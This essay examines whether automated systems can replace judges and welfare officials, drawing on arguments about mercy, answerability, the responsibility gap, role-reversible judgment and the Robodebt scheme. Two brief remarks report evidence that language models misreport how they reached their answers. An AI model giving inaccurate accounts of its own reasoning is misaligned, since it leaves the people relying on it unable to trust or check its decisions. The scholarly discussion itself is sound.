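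Or it might mean performing the act of mercy, in which someone with the right to punish a person chooses not to, out of compassion. A machine that feels nothing can't do that, so the third line, understood this way, is plausible for machines without feelings. To make it true of all possible machines, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would have to show that none could ever feel compassion, a large claim about minds that doesn't follow from the nature of mercy.

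They would also need a stronger first premise. It is easy to see why a legal system should sometimes punish less than it may, but less obvious that the leniency must come from a compassionate official. The dying man whose debt is cancelled has the same money whether an official pitied him or a program selected him. He may value the official's pity for its own sake. But few people would blame him for choosing a program that cancelled all of his debt over a sympathetic official who cancelled half.

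A better argument for the third line is that turning mercy into a rule seems to abolish it. Suppose the legislature wants to be merciful and passes a rule that the office will cancel the debts of anyone with less than a year to live. Software could apply this rule, but the dying man would now have a right to the cancellation and could sue if he didn't get it, so it would no longer be mercy. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, similarly describes mercy as undeserved by definition and as something legal rules can't fully explain. Even so, the legislators were merciful when they passed the rule, and the debtors are better off than if they had to hope for a kind official. The summary concludes only that mercy will be "far harder to automate", a more modest claim than the one from 2023 and much easier to defend.

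The first line of argument also has critics. *Mercy in Context*, an article in the Texas Law Review, begins with several of them. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy called mercy a vice, "a product of morally dangerous sentimentality", and the legal scholar Dan Markel argued that it undermines reciprocity and fair dealing. Others think criminal courts can't show mercy without contradicting their purpose, because retributive justice, as the philosopher Ransome explains, requires punishment to be proportionate to the wrong. If three years is the proportionate sentence for a robbery, two years is too little. Mercy also has defenders, including Martha Nussbaum, Claudia Card and Antony Duff.

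One can avoid the contradiction by treating the deserved sentence as a maximum. Justice then permits three years without demanding it, and a judge who imposes two years treats nobody too harshly. This section has therefore defined mercy as giving less punishment than justice permits. But this definition doesn't answer Markel's worry about fair dealing. If two men commit the same robbery and the judge takes a year off only one man's sentence, the other still gets no more than he deserves, but he may want to know why his sentence wasn't reduced.

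### Deciding for reasons

Other writers think machines fall short in how they reach an answer. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines two creatures that predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. A Martian does it by tracking every particle in the universe, and a "syntax monster" does it by tracking patterns in all the texts people have written. Suppose each becomes a judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian's truthful answer would be about the arrangement of particles, and the monster's would be about the arrangement of letters. Neither is even an attempt to justify the order, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could chuckle and walk away.

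He argues that AI judges would be in the same position, because they reach their outputs through statistical correlations. A legal decision should have a normative rationale, meaning that the judge made it on grounds at least intended to justify it. An AI's decision would lack one, however accurate it was.

This resembles John Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions for manipulating symbols. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand its words either. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi says his argument doesn't depend on Searle's. He is willing to grant that machines fully understand what they write, and even that they may become conscious. This helps his argument, since it is hard to establish what a machine understands, but it also makes his conclusion more surprising. If a machine understood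 the law, the facts and the reasons for ordering payment, it would seem able to decide for those reasons.

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, thinks an AI judge need only write persuasive legal arguments for its decisions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the reasons written for a decision are not the reasons the judge made it. Someone who enforced orders based on the positions of the planets could hire a lawyer to write good opinions justifying the orders, but they would still be based on the planets. The reply is good, and it matters in practice because there is evidence that models sometimes misreport how they reached an answer.

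Human judges are a harder case, because their decisions come from the activity of brain cells, which isn't an attempt to justify anything either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that this compares the wrong levels. In his view, brain cells correspond to the electrical activity in a computer's circuits, but normative reasoning emerges from brain cells, while only statistics emerge from circuits. That last claim is the point in dispute. Even if a network produces its output statistically, there may be a higher level at which to describe it, just as there is more to what a judge does than biology. He supports his claim by arguing that all such systems merely predict what people would regard as correct. A chess program that learns only by playing against itself seems to be a counterexample. It picks moves because they tend to win, including some that no expert would have made. It still relies on correlations,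 but not on correlations with human opinion.

He acknowledges that juries raise a powerful objection, since they give no reasons and their members may vote guilty on different grounds. He sketches several replies but isn't sure that any succeeds. One is that jurors only find facts, for which correlations are good enough. If so, a welfare office could let a model work out a claimant's income and use a written rule to decide what follows from it. In his view, traffic lights and breathalysers already work like this, because they supply a fact and the law determines what people must do. The argument therefore seems to apply mainly to decisions in which the machine has to weigh reasons itself, which excludes a good deal of automated welfare.

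The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses notes in *Artificial intelligence* (2024) that we would not replace elections with opinion polls, even if the polls were almost never wrong. What matters is that voters decide, and in her view it matters similarly that a judge exercises judgement rather than predicting or simulating it. But votes count because citizens have the authority to choose their government. The analogy would extend to judges if their authority also depended on their being people, but the fact that judging takes judgement does not by itself show this.

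In *Artificial Wisdom?*, Joshua Davis (2019), a law professor at the University of San Francisco, offers what he calls the beginnings of an argument that the need for moral judgement may limit what machines can do in law. Legal practice requires moral judgement, which may require a first-person perspective (a point of view from which one experiences things and makes choices), and machines may be incapable of having one. Davis assumes that machines will eventually surpass us in everything factual. But facts alone may never determine what anyone should value, so a machine that cannot choose ultimate ends would not gain that ability by becoming more intelligent.

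Davis's claim that law requires moral judgement is the most secure of the three. Even legal positivists, who deny that the content of the law ultimately depends on morality, mostly accept that judges need moral judgement to apply it. Davis uses Ronald Dworkin's theory to show how the work of judging might be divided between machines and people. Dworkin thought that a judge interpreting the law asks how well a reading fits the existing statutes and cases, and how well it can be morally justified. A machine might be excellent at judging fit but hopeless at moral justification, although Davis warns that the two are hard to separate in practice.

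The step from moral judgement to a first-person perspective is weaker. When a judge decides whether four years is too harsh for a theft, the legislature has already chosen most of the ultimate ends, and she is usually working out what they require. A machine with no point of view might consistently give answers that thoughtful people found as good as hers. If Davis replied that these answers would not be real moral judgements, he might be right, but he would still need to explain to the thief why a real moral judgement is better for him than an equally good answer from a machine.

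### Language models and the sympathetic defendant

Experiments can at least show how language models behave when they do a judge's task. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to about 30 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent (the rulings of earlier courts) or went against it. The defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal.

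Spamann and Klöhn found that sympathy for the defendant affected the judges' decisions, but they could detect no effect of precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, as law students had done with the same materials. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make it decide more like the judges, with limited success. They called GPT-4o a formalist judge, meaning one who goes by the legal rules and little else.

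In another experiment, Daniel Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges a dispute about a car accident and asked them which state's law applied. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, and only weak evidence that the law did. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-5, which reached the legally expected answer every time, compared with 52 per cent for the judges. Some versions of the case used a flexible standard instead of a firm rule, so a judge who departed from the expected answer was not necessarily wrong. These results support the earlier finding that models follow the law closely, using a newer model and a different case. The evidence that judges respond to sympathy still comes from a small group deciding one unusual appeal.

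Neither experiment tested mercy. In the war crimes case, the court had to decide whether the conviction was legally sound, which does not depend on how pleasant the defendant is. GPT-4o was right to ignore the defendant's manner, and the judges who responded to it gave different legal answers to people with the same legal case. To test mercy, researchers would need a sentencing decision in which the law allows leniency and the judge may properly consider details such as a terminal illness. A model that ignored the illness would then miss a proper reason for leniency.

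Even where leniency is lawful, sympathy is an unreliable guide to who should get it. Officials tend to feel it more readily for people who express themselves well or remind them of someone they know. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that replacing officials' discretion with automated systems can make people freer and more equal, because they no longer depend on an individual official's will. A debtor who has to look pitiful to get leniency from an official has some reason to agree. Bennett Moses also warns against resting the case for human judges on empathy. She writes that empathy can help a litigant feel heard and cope with losing, but that many judges, particularly in higher courts, would play down its importance to their work.

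Suppose 100 dying debtors are in the same position, and officials cancel the debts of 40, mostly those who write good letters. An automated system that collected every debt would treat all 100 equally, but it would leave those 40 much worse off without helping the other 60. If the office thinks dying is a good enough reason to cancel a debt, it can cancel all 100, and a program could do that without reading any letters. If it can't afford to, it could choose 40 by lot, which would at least give the people who write badly a chance.

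Sympathy is more useful where nobody has yet recognised the reason for leniency. The first official to cancel a dying man's debt may have acted because his letter moved her, before any rule mentioned terminal illness. Her office could then ask whether the same reason applied to other debtors and write a rule for them. That way, her sympathy also helps people whose letters are less moving, provided she tells her colleagues why she made the exception and they can challenge it.

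## Someone who answers for the decision

If an official cancels a debt, a colleague who thinks she was wrong can ask her why she did it. If her reasons were bad, he can blame her, and she can admit that she was at fault. This makes her answerable for the decision, which is more than having caused it or being liable for it. Suppose a storm floods a data centre and 1,000 people miss a benefit payment. The storm caused their loss but isn't answerable for it, because a storm has no reasons. The agency may be liable, meaning that the law makes it pay compensation, even if none of its staff were at fault.

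Software can cause a refusal, and a legislature could set up a fund to compensate people for the software's mistakes. If a claimant still loses something when no person decides her case, it may be someone she can ask to justify the refusal and who can accept the blame if it was wrong.

### Tasioulas on results and process

Tasioulas (2023) defends this idea at length in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. He discusses machines that would replace appellate judges, who mostly decide what the law requires on a given set of facts. To make the case for the machines as strong as possible, he judges the machines only by the rule of law in a narrow sense, leaving aside democracy, equity and mercy. In this sense, laws must be public, clear and stable, and officials must apply the laws they have announced. He follows the legal philosopher Lon Fuller in calling the last requirement congruence.

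If only results count, machines might do very well on congruence. Eugene Volokh, who would accept an AI judge whose opinions persuaded experts, holds that "what matters is the result, not the process". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that algorithms would end the inconsistency among American asylum judges, one of whom admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Tasioulas also has doubts about results, for example that people who stop deciding cases may lose the skill they need to check the machine. But only his argument about process, not his doubts about results, bears on the judgement about automated government.

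Tasioulas begins with the choice of a life partner, which he thinks someone has reason to make herself even if her parents would choose better. He thinks that how a court reaches its decision matters too, because the main point of the rule of law is to respect people's rational autonomy. This is their capacity to step back from their inclinations, weigh reasons and act on the result. He argues that a machine without this capacity can't fully respect it in others, and that its decisions would lack three things.

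One concern is that a deep-learning system's output may have no explanation, or only one that experts can follow. Even a clear explanation may not justify the decision. For example, a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on whether there was snow in the picture, which explained its answers but was a bad reason for them. A machine may also give a proper legal justification for a result it reached in some other way. There is evidence that language models misreport their reasons, though officials do too.

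Tasioulas thinks answerability would be missing even if engineers solved all these problems. A human judge commits herself to deciding according to the law, and to a particular result as the one it requires in this case. She can therefore take responsibility for that result, and a litigant can value this even if he loses and thinks she is badly wrong. Tasioulas quotes Dhami, the psychologist who observed London's bail hearings, as saying that the offenders she had worked with preferred a human judge even knowing that the judge might make more errors. This is only an anecdote, and Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. But the offenders had experience of the criminal courts, whereas most survey respondents were only imagining a defendant's position.

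The third is reciprocity, in which judges and citizens recognise each other as people who guide their conduct by the same law. Tasioulas illustrates it with an example from Plato, in which a doctor who treats free citizens discusses their illness with them and asks for their consent, while a slave doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing.

Tasioulas leaves open whether machines may sometimes replace judges. He accepts that courts must weigh these values against gains in consistency and efficiency, and expects the answer to vary by use. He also accepts that real judges may fall well short of his ideals, but replies that human judging at least makes those ideals achievable, which gives people hope. That hope is worth less to a claimant whose benefits office has never explained a decision properly and is unlikely to explain hers.

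In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, largely agrees with Tasioulas and thinks his analysis confirms what many judges already feel about their work. She also warns of "technology creep", in which software shapes decisions that judges still officially make. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses a system called VICTOR to filter appeals, and some Chinese courts use a platform called Phoenix to draft judgments, which a judge then reviews and signs. The judge answers for the result, but may be unable to say what standards the software applied.

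Stern's remarks about juries are harder to reconcile with Tasioulas's account. People accept jury verdicts even though, as she points out, these lack explainability, reciprocity and the accountability that reasons provide. She suggests that the real problem with machines may be that they entirely lack the human and moral framework people associate with justice. This seems to describe the worry correctly, but it does not explain what the framework does for the defendant. A juror could perhaps justify her vote, but a convicted man has no right to make her do so. Either the state does not always owe people a decider who will answer to them, or jury trials have a serious defect that we tolerate for their other advantages.

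### Who made this decision?

The argument from answerability applies to more than appellate courts. In general form it runs:

1. When the state uses its power over someone, it owes her somebody who can justify the decision to her and accept blame for it.
2. A machine can do neither.
3. Under full automation, nobody else made this decision.
4. So the state has not given her something it owes her.

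The second premise is partly out of date, because a language model can write a justification and respond to questions about it. Accepting blame is harder for a program. It can print an apology, but an apology means little from something that doesn't mind having done wrong. Engineers can correct the program so that it doesn't repeat the mistake, which is one purpose of blame. Tasioulas limits his claim to current technology and to advanced systems that only pursue the goals people give them. If a machine could judge which goals were worth having, commit itself to some of them and regret failing, the premise might not be true of it.

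One objection to the third premise is that the minister who approved the system, the agency that runs it or the designers who built it could answer for its decisions. The premise is false for simple rules. When a legislature sets an income limit for a heating allowance, it decides the case of every household above the limit, and software that compares a household's income with the limit makes no further decision for anyone to answer for. A household that thinks the limit is unfair should complain to the legislators, because an official who typed in the figures could only say that she had followed the rule.

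The premise is more plausible for a program that weighs a disability claimant's scans, diagnosis and job history in a way its designers never considered. The minister wanted a faster service and the designers wanted a program that did well on past claims, but none of them formed a view about whether the claimant could work.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for what they do. To be responsible for a machine's behaviour, a person must know roughly how it will behave and have some control over it. The maker of a lift can test its cables, so we can blame him if one breaks. But if a machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour depends on data its maker never saw, and its operator may be no better at predicting it. Matthias concluded that we must either stop using such machines or accept a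 gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

One reply is that people who release a machine they cannot predict are responsible for taking that risk. The director of the disability office knows roughly how many claims her program will get wrong, though not which ones. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that machines usually collaborate with people who set the goals, supervise the work and can stop them, so those people remain responsible. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. An agency could also appoint someone to take responsibility for whatever the program does, though it would be unfair to blame a person who had no control over it.

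These replies work well if somebody was careless. But suppose the director tested the program thoroughly and chose it because it makes fewer mistakes than her officials. She has done nothing wrong, and a claimant whom the program wrongly refuses has nobody to blame. A claimant may also have nobody to blame when a careful official relies on a misleading medical report, but the official, unlike the program, can still admit that the decision was theirs and that it was wrong.

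Tasioulas agrees that people remain answerable for designing and adopting a system, but calls this "distal" answerability, which they owe to everyone the system affects as a group. A judge answers more directly to the person in front of her. In his view, automation may remove one kind of responsibility that we have reason to value, rather than leave a gap in responsibility.

### Answering for a policy or for a case

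The director can justify her policy to the woman whom the program wrongly refused by explaining that it makes 300 fewer mistakes a year. She could give every other claimant the same explanation. It doesn't tell this woman why the office thinks she can work, so justifying the policy doesn't answer for the decision in her case.

A person could still answer for a decision after a program has made it. Suppose the program refuses 5,000 claims a year and 1,000 people object. An official could review each of those 1,000 claims and either reverse the refusal or defend it in her own name. Strictly, she would answer for upholding the decision, not for making it, but this would matter little to most claimants if she had the time to judge each claim properly and the power to change the result.

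The argument from answerability therefore supports a right to human review better than it supports a ban on automated decisions. Review is a poor substitute when the harm comes first, as when a defendant spends a week in jail before anyone looks at his case. It also helps only those who ask for it. But many human decisions also leave people with no one to answer for them. A claimant who gets a standard letter from a large office may never learn which official refused her or what that official's reasons were.

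### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how people can fail to answer for both policies and cases. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the method:

1. Take the person's income for the whole year from tax records.
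2. Divide it by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
3. Compare the average with what she reported for each fortnight in which she received benefits.
4. If the average is higher, invite her to show that she reported correctly.
5. If she doesn't, demand repayment of the benefits to which the extra income would have disentitled her.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits until June. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her $26,000 for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the system calculates $1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight she claimed. To prove otherwise, she might need payslips from years ago, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

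The National Anti-Corruption Commission heard evidence that officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but only as a last resort. They usually tried to contact the person and sought information from others, such as employers, but Robodebt skipped these steps. The proposal included estimates of 866,857 checks and about A$1 billion in savings.

Jones, in *Fearful and forceless*, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion and the number of people affected at 433,000, while the Australian Greens' *Robodebt* puts it at 453,000. At the peak in 2017, the department sent 20,000 debt notices a week without explaining how it had calculated the debts. The Greens cite the Royal Commission's conclusion that the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million after refunds and other expenses.

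By the end of 2016, critics said that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme continued until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law. The government then stopped relying on averaging alone, cancelled the debts based on it and promised refunds.

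In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the proposal ministers approved in March 2015 left out both the averaging and the legal obstacles to it, although the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging was unlawful. It found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, took the proposal to Cabinet without necessary information about what it involved (The New Daily, 2023). It also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. In a sealed chapter, it referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

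That commission at first declined to investigate, but opened an investigation after an inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it reported that Mark Withnell of Human Services had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had done so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions to the investigators were not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

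The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he understood that the proposal involved averaging and had been warned that this was against the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that he had relied on his department's later assurance that the law did not need to change. The proposal was one of 51 in his budget submission, and its investigators thought a minister could not re-examine each one as an expert would. They wrote that a minister is ultimately responsible for a department's failure, but not necessarily because of "any personal failing".

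This weakens the claim that the minister who chose an automated system can answer for its decisions. If the findings on Morrison are right, he approved the scheme without knowing that it was unlawful. The Department of Social Services relied on Human Services, the Cabinet relied on both, and no official had judged the cases of the people who received the notices. The unpredictable learning that worried Matthias did not cause this dispersal of blame, because anyone could have worked out the system's results with a calculator.

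But Robodebt also shows that human officials can evade responsibility. Withnell and Wilson could have justified their actions or admitted fault, but instead misled colleagues and investigators. Keeping people in charge means someone can answer for a decision, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous individual appeals while the Robodebt scheme carried on. Each successful appeal helped one person, but to stop the scheme, somebody with power over it had to read those decisions and accept that they applied to everyone else.

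The government also paid and apologised without fully accepting blame. It agreed in 2020 to settle a class action by the scheme's victims, and TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients* reports that Morrison apologised in Parliament for the distress but did not admit legal liability. In 2017, the benefits agency took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She called the decision not to pursue criminal charges "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). A refund could return her money, but she also wanted somebody to face consequences.

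The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain their systems in plain language and publish the underlying rules, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit the systems. The Vietnamese news report *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (Tin Tức) says that the Australian government has still not announced when it will publish a draft legal framework. In September 2026, Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when a system had decided their case, explain the basis for the decision and guarantee a right to review.

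Robodebt is poor evidence about accurate systems, because its method was unlawful and often gave the wrong answer. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission found that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. But the officials who used to look for payslips were valuable mainly because they prevented false debts, which a program that collected the right payslips could also have prevented.

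### The weight of a hard decision

A judge who sends a young man to prison for 30 years may think about him for the rest of her life, whereas a program won't. This may be part of answering for the decision, even if it burdens her and does the prisoner no good, because a person who could never feel guilt or regret would have trouble accepting blame sincerely.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of the driver if he felt no worse than a bystander. His regret can't help the child, yet it seems the right response to what he has done. A prisoner might similarly think that if the state takes 30 years of his life, somebody should feel how serious that is.

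People sometimes want no one to bear responsibility for a decision. Some firing squads load one rifle with a blank so that no member can be sure they fired a fatal shot. John Danaher, another philosopher, argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because leaving a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the moral and psychological burden of making it. Fear of blame can also make decisions worse, as it may have done in Kentucky's bail hearings.

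Feeling the weight of a decision probably matters more for some decisions than for others. A mother who permanently loses custody of her child could reasonably want someone to have found that decision hard, even if it was correct. She would have much less reason to want this if she were refused a heating allowance, and an official who decides 40 such claims a day could hardly agonise over each one.

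## Respect and equality between decider and decision subject

A mother who may lose custody of her child may want the judge to do more than find the decision hard. Even if he rules against her, she may want him to recognise her right to object and not to look down on her. Both wishes concern how the judge relates to her. One account of this relation is Tasioulas's reciprocity, in which judges and citizens recognise each other as people guided by the same law. Other accounts have clearer implications for a welfare office, and some of them support automated decisions.

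### Recognising a person's claim

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines somebody standing on your foot. You could ask him to move because pain is bad, which is also a reason for a passer-by to pull him off. Or you could tell him to get off because he has no right to stand there, which appeals to your authority to make claims on him. For Darwall, respecting people includes recognising that they have this authority, whatever you think of their character.

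People who apply for a benefit claim it as a right. A charity that helps a disabled woman because poverty is bad may decide to help someone else instead, and she would have no grounds for complaint. But if she meets the legal test for a benefit, the disability office owes her the money, and she can demand it.

Darwall also holds that a person can address a demand only to someone who can recognise it as one. If so, a claimant can't make demands on a program, but her demand is on the state. The people who run the state can recognise it by passing a law that entitles her to the money, installing a program that pays valid claims, and letting her go to court if it doesn't pay. Darwall's idea therefore supports having people decide claims only if someone must also recognise her when the office decides her particular case.

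Philosophers have made a similar argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow builds on Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, an attack should remain a relation between people in which the attacker acknowledges the victim as a person. Sparrow thinks a machine that picks its own victims threatens this relation. The relation is already weak when a gunner fires at people miles away, but somebody has at least decided to attack them.

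Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that there is something wrong with using an autonomous weapon even if it chooses targets as well as the best soldier, because it can't choose them for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who enlists in a just war because it lets him kill members of a group he hates. He attacks only legitimate targets, yet most people would be reluctant to send him. The weapon differs from the racist, however, because it has no reasons at all. If it isn't an agent, perhaps only the commander's reasons matter, and those may be good. A defender could answer that the commander never considered the particular man who died, just as the director of the disability office forms no view about whether a particular claimant can work.

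Even if the argument is right about killing, it applies poorly to refusing someone a benefit. An attack takes a man's life, and he cannot object afterwards. An office that correctly refuses a benefit to a woman who can work takes nothing she had a right to, and it can still hear her objection later. Detention and deportation are closer to the military case because officials use physical force. Removing a child from a family is also closer because no later hearing can give back the lost years.

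The racist soldier has a counterpart in a welfare office. Suppose an official dislikes immigrants and took his job for the pleasure of refusing them. He refuses only invalid claims, because he would be sacked otherwise. An immigrant whom he correctly refuses could still feel wronged if she learned why he enjoys his work. She would not have this grievance if a program had refused her claim.

Most officials are not like him, but many are indifferent. An indifferent official might apply the legal test correctly while thinking about something else. He acts for the right reason in a minimal sense, since he refuses the woman because he believes she can work. If that is enough for respect, it is hard to see why she should value such respect much. If respect requires him to care about her as a person, he fails to respect her, as do many other competent officials.

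One could reply that an indifferent official is at least able to care, and that a claimant might get through to him. The value of this possibility depends on how often it happens. Suppose that of 100 refused claimants, 20 deal with an attentive official, 70 with an indifferent one and 10 with a contemptuous one. Replacing the officials with a program would deprive 20 claimants of respect and spare 10 contempt. If contempt is more than twice as bad as respect is good, the office would treat claimants better overall by using the program. The argument from respect is therefore a reason to keep officials who respect people, but not officials in general.

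### A judge who could be the defendant

A judge can also be a defendant's equal in a more formal sense, by living under the same law. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, based a defence of human judgement on this idea, four years before their argument about mercy. They expected the usual defence, that people catch errors which machines miss, to wear thin as the technology improved. Their own argument runs roughly as follows:

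1. In a democracy, whoever judges other people should be open to the same process and the same consequences.
2. This openness is valuable even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. It makes judges take seriously what they do to people, and it makes judgement a form of self-rule.
3. A machine is not open to the process or its consequences.
4. So a democracy has a reason to keep human judges, however accurate machines become.

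The opening premise is appealing. People have long objected to kings who exempted themselves from their own laws, and a judge who could never be a defendant might seem similar.

The next premise combines a claim about care with a claim about self-rule. Psychologists would have to establish whether judges take more care because they could be defendants. If that care matters only because it improves decisions, its value is instrumental, and the disability example already accounts for it by assuming a machine whose outcomes are at least as good. The separate claim about self-rule is that a juror can tell a defendant that they both belong to a public that has imposed this law on itself, and that this time it happens to apply to him.

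Juries are Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example. Twelve people leave their ordinary lives to judge a neighbour, then go home, and any of them could later be charged with a crime. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this possibility explains some central features of juries and is among the best reasons to keep them, though they don't claim that anyone invented juries for this reason. Frank Pasquale, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2019, quotes their view that jurors respond "as humans, not as officials". They think a jury therefore helps the legal system recognise the human toll of judgement, even when a professional judge would have reached the same verdict.

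Real juries don't fully meet the principle. Many American states bar people with felony convictions from serving, at least for a time. When someone under such a ban is tried again, the jurors could one day be on trial themselves, but he could not serve on a jury. Supporters of the principle should probably want to change that rule.

Present software can't be punished. Someone can delete a program, but it has no liberty to lose and doesn't mind being deleted. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson tell "sci-fi enthusiasts" that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants. That may concede too much. Suppose a court punished a robot by switching it off for a year, and the robot noticed only that the date had changed. It would lose far less than a person imprisoned for the same time. Role-reversibility would then require a robot judge that could suffer as a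 human defendant does, not just one that could be put on trial.

Pasquale extends the argument beyond criminal trials. He thinks people are owed a decider who can understand what it is like to endure the boredom and violence of prison, or the need that follows losing a benefit. He also cites *Morgan v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held that the person who hears a case must be the one who decides it. That rule counts against an office where a caseworker listens to claimants and a machine decides.

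### Reaching the same ends another way

Two children can share a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses first. The child who cuts takes care to cut evenly because he gets whichever piece is left. The rule is useful because people might otherwise cut unevenly, so it would serve no purpose for a machine that always cut the cake exactly in half.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes this kind of reply in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. A democracy needs it while judges are human, but may not need it once machines replace them, because machines may achieve the same ends in other ways. More generally, he thinks that when a technology disrupts an old practice, we should separately examine the formal and substantive ideals that used to go together.

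His reply is convincing if the aim is to stop judges from making harsh decisions that they would never accept for themselves, since a program has no interest in exempting itself. It is less convincing if the aim is a certain relation between the judge and the defendant, because then the judge's own exposure to such decisions is part of what people value, not just a means to it. The children in the cake example want equal slices, but a defendant may also want a fellow citizen to judge him.

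Even when a program does the sentencing, the defendant could be the equal of the people responsible for it. If it could also sentence the legislators who adopt it, the engineers who build it and the voters who support it, they live under the rules they impose on him. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could object that none of these people judged his case. Whether citizens rule themselves when they jointly choose a machine depends on who has the right to govern, as well as on whether the machine's decisions could apply to them.

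Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply shows only that role-reversibility may be the wrong objection to AI judges. He rejects them on a different ground in his later paper about the Martian judge.

### Judges who will never be in that position

The principle is harder to apply to judges who decide cases they will never face. A judge on a secure salary may rule on welfare claims for 30 years without any prospect of making one. A judge who was born a citizen may order deportations but can't be deported. Whether either of them satisfies the principle depends on what it means to be open to the same decision:

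| Meaning | Wealthy judge in a welfare case | Citizen judge in a deportation case | Present-day machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law could apply to the judge | Yes | No | No |
| The judge has a realistic chance of facing it | Hardly | No | No |
| The judge can imagine what it would be like | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

The legal meaning is the clearest, but it gives the welfare claimant very little. Anatole France mocked the "majestic equality" of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. A judge who will never need to sleep there is subject to that law only in a formal sense. Citizen judges who order deportations can't be deported themselves, and neither can machines, so this meaning can't be a reason to prefer those judges.

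If role-reversibility is understood realistically, both judges fail to meet it. The principle would then require judges with particular backgrounds, not just human judges. Some British tribunals that hear disability benefit appeals include a member who is disabled or has worked with disabled people. Similarly, former claimants could sit on welfare tribunals, and naturalised citizens could hear deportation cases. If the state made no effort to appoint such people, supporters of role-reversibility would object to its judges for much the same reason they object to a machine.

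Both judges pass under the imaginative meaning. This reading also seems closest to what Pasquale wants, but it replaces equal exposure with a capacity for sympathy. A judge who has never been poor may imagine poverty badly, and a judge who has escaped it may be harsh with people who haven't. The principle is most persuasive in ordinary criminal law, where almost anyone could face a charge and everyone can be physically imprisoned. It is weakest in immigration law, where the existing courts don't meet it.

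### Equality without a rank

A judge could live under the same law as a claimant and still act as her superior. Some philosophers think that what matters about equality is whether people relate to each other as equals or as superior and inferior. In *The Pecking Order*, a review of a book by Niko Kolodny, Wilson (2024) traces much of the current debate to Elizabeth Anderson's article "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999). Anderson argued that the point of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals. She was responding to philosophers who saw equality mainly as compensating people for bad luck.

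She imagined letters that a state equality board might send with its compensation payments. One would tell disabled people, in effect, that the state was paying them because their lives were less worth living than other people's. The letter would insult them even though the sum was right, which illustrates how a procedure can have relational faults when its outcomes are correct. But the fault lies in the state's grounds for paying, so the letter would be no less insulting if an official sent it instead of a program. A program could also print a much better letter.

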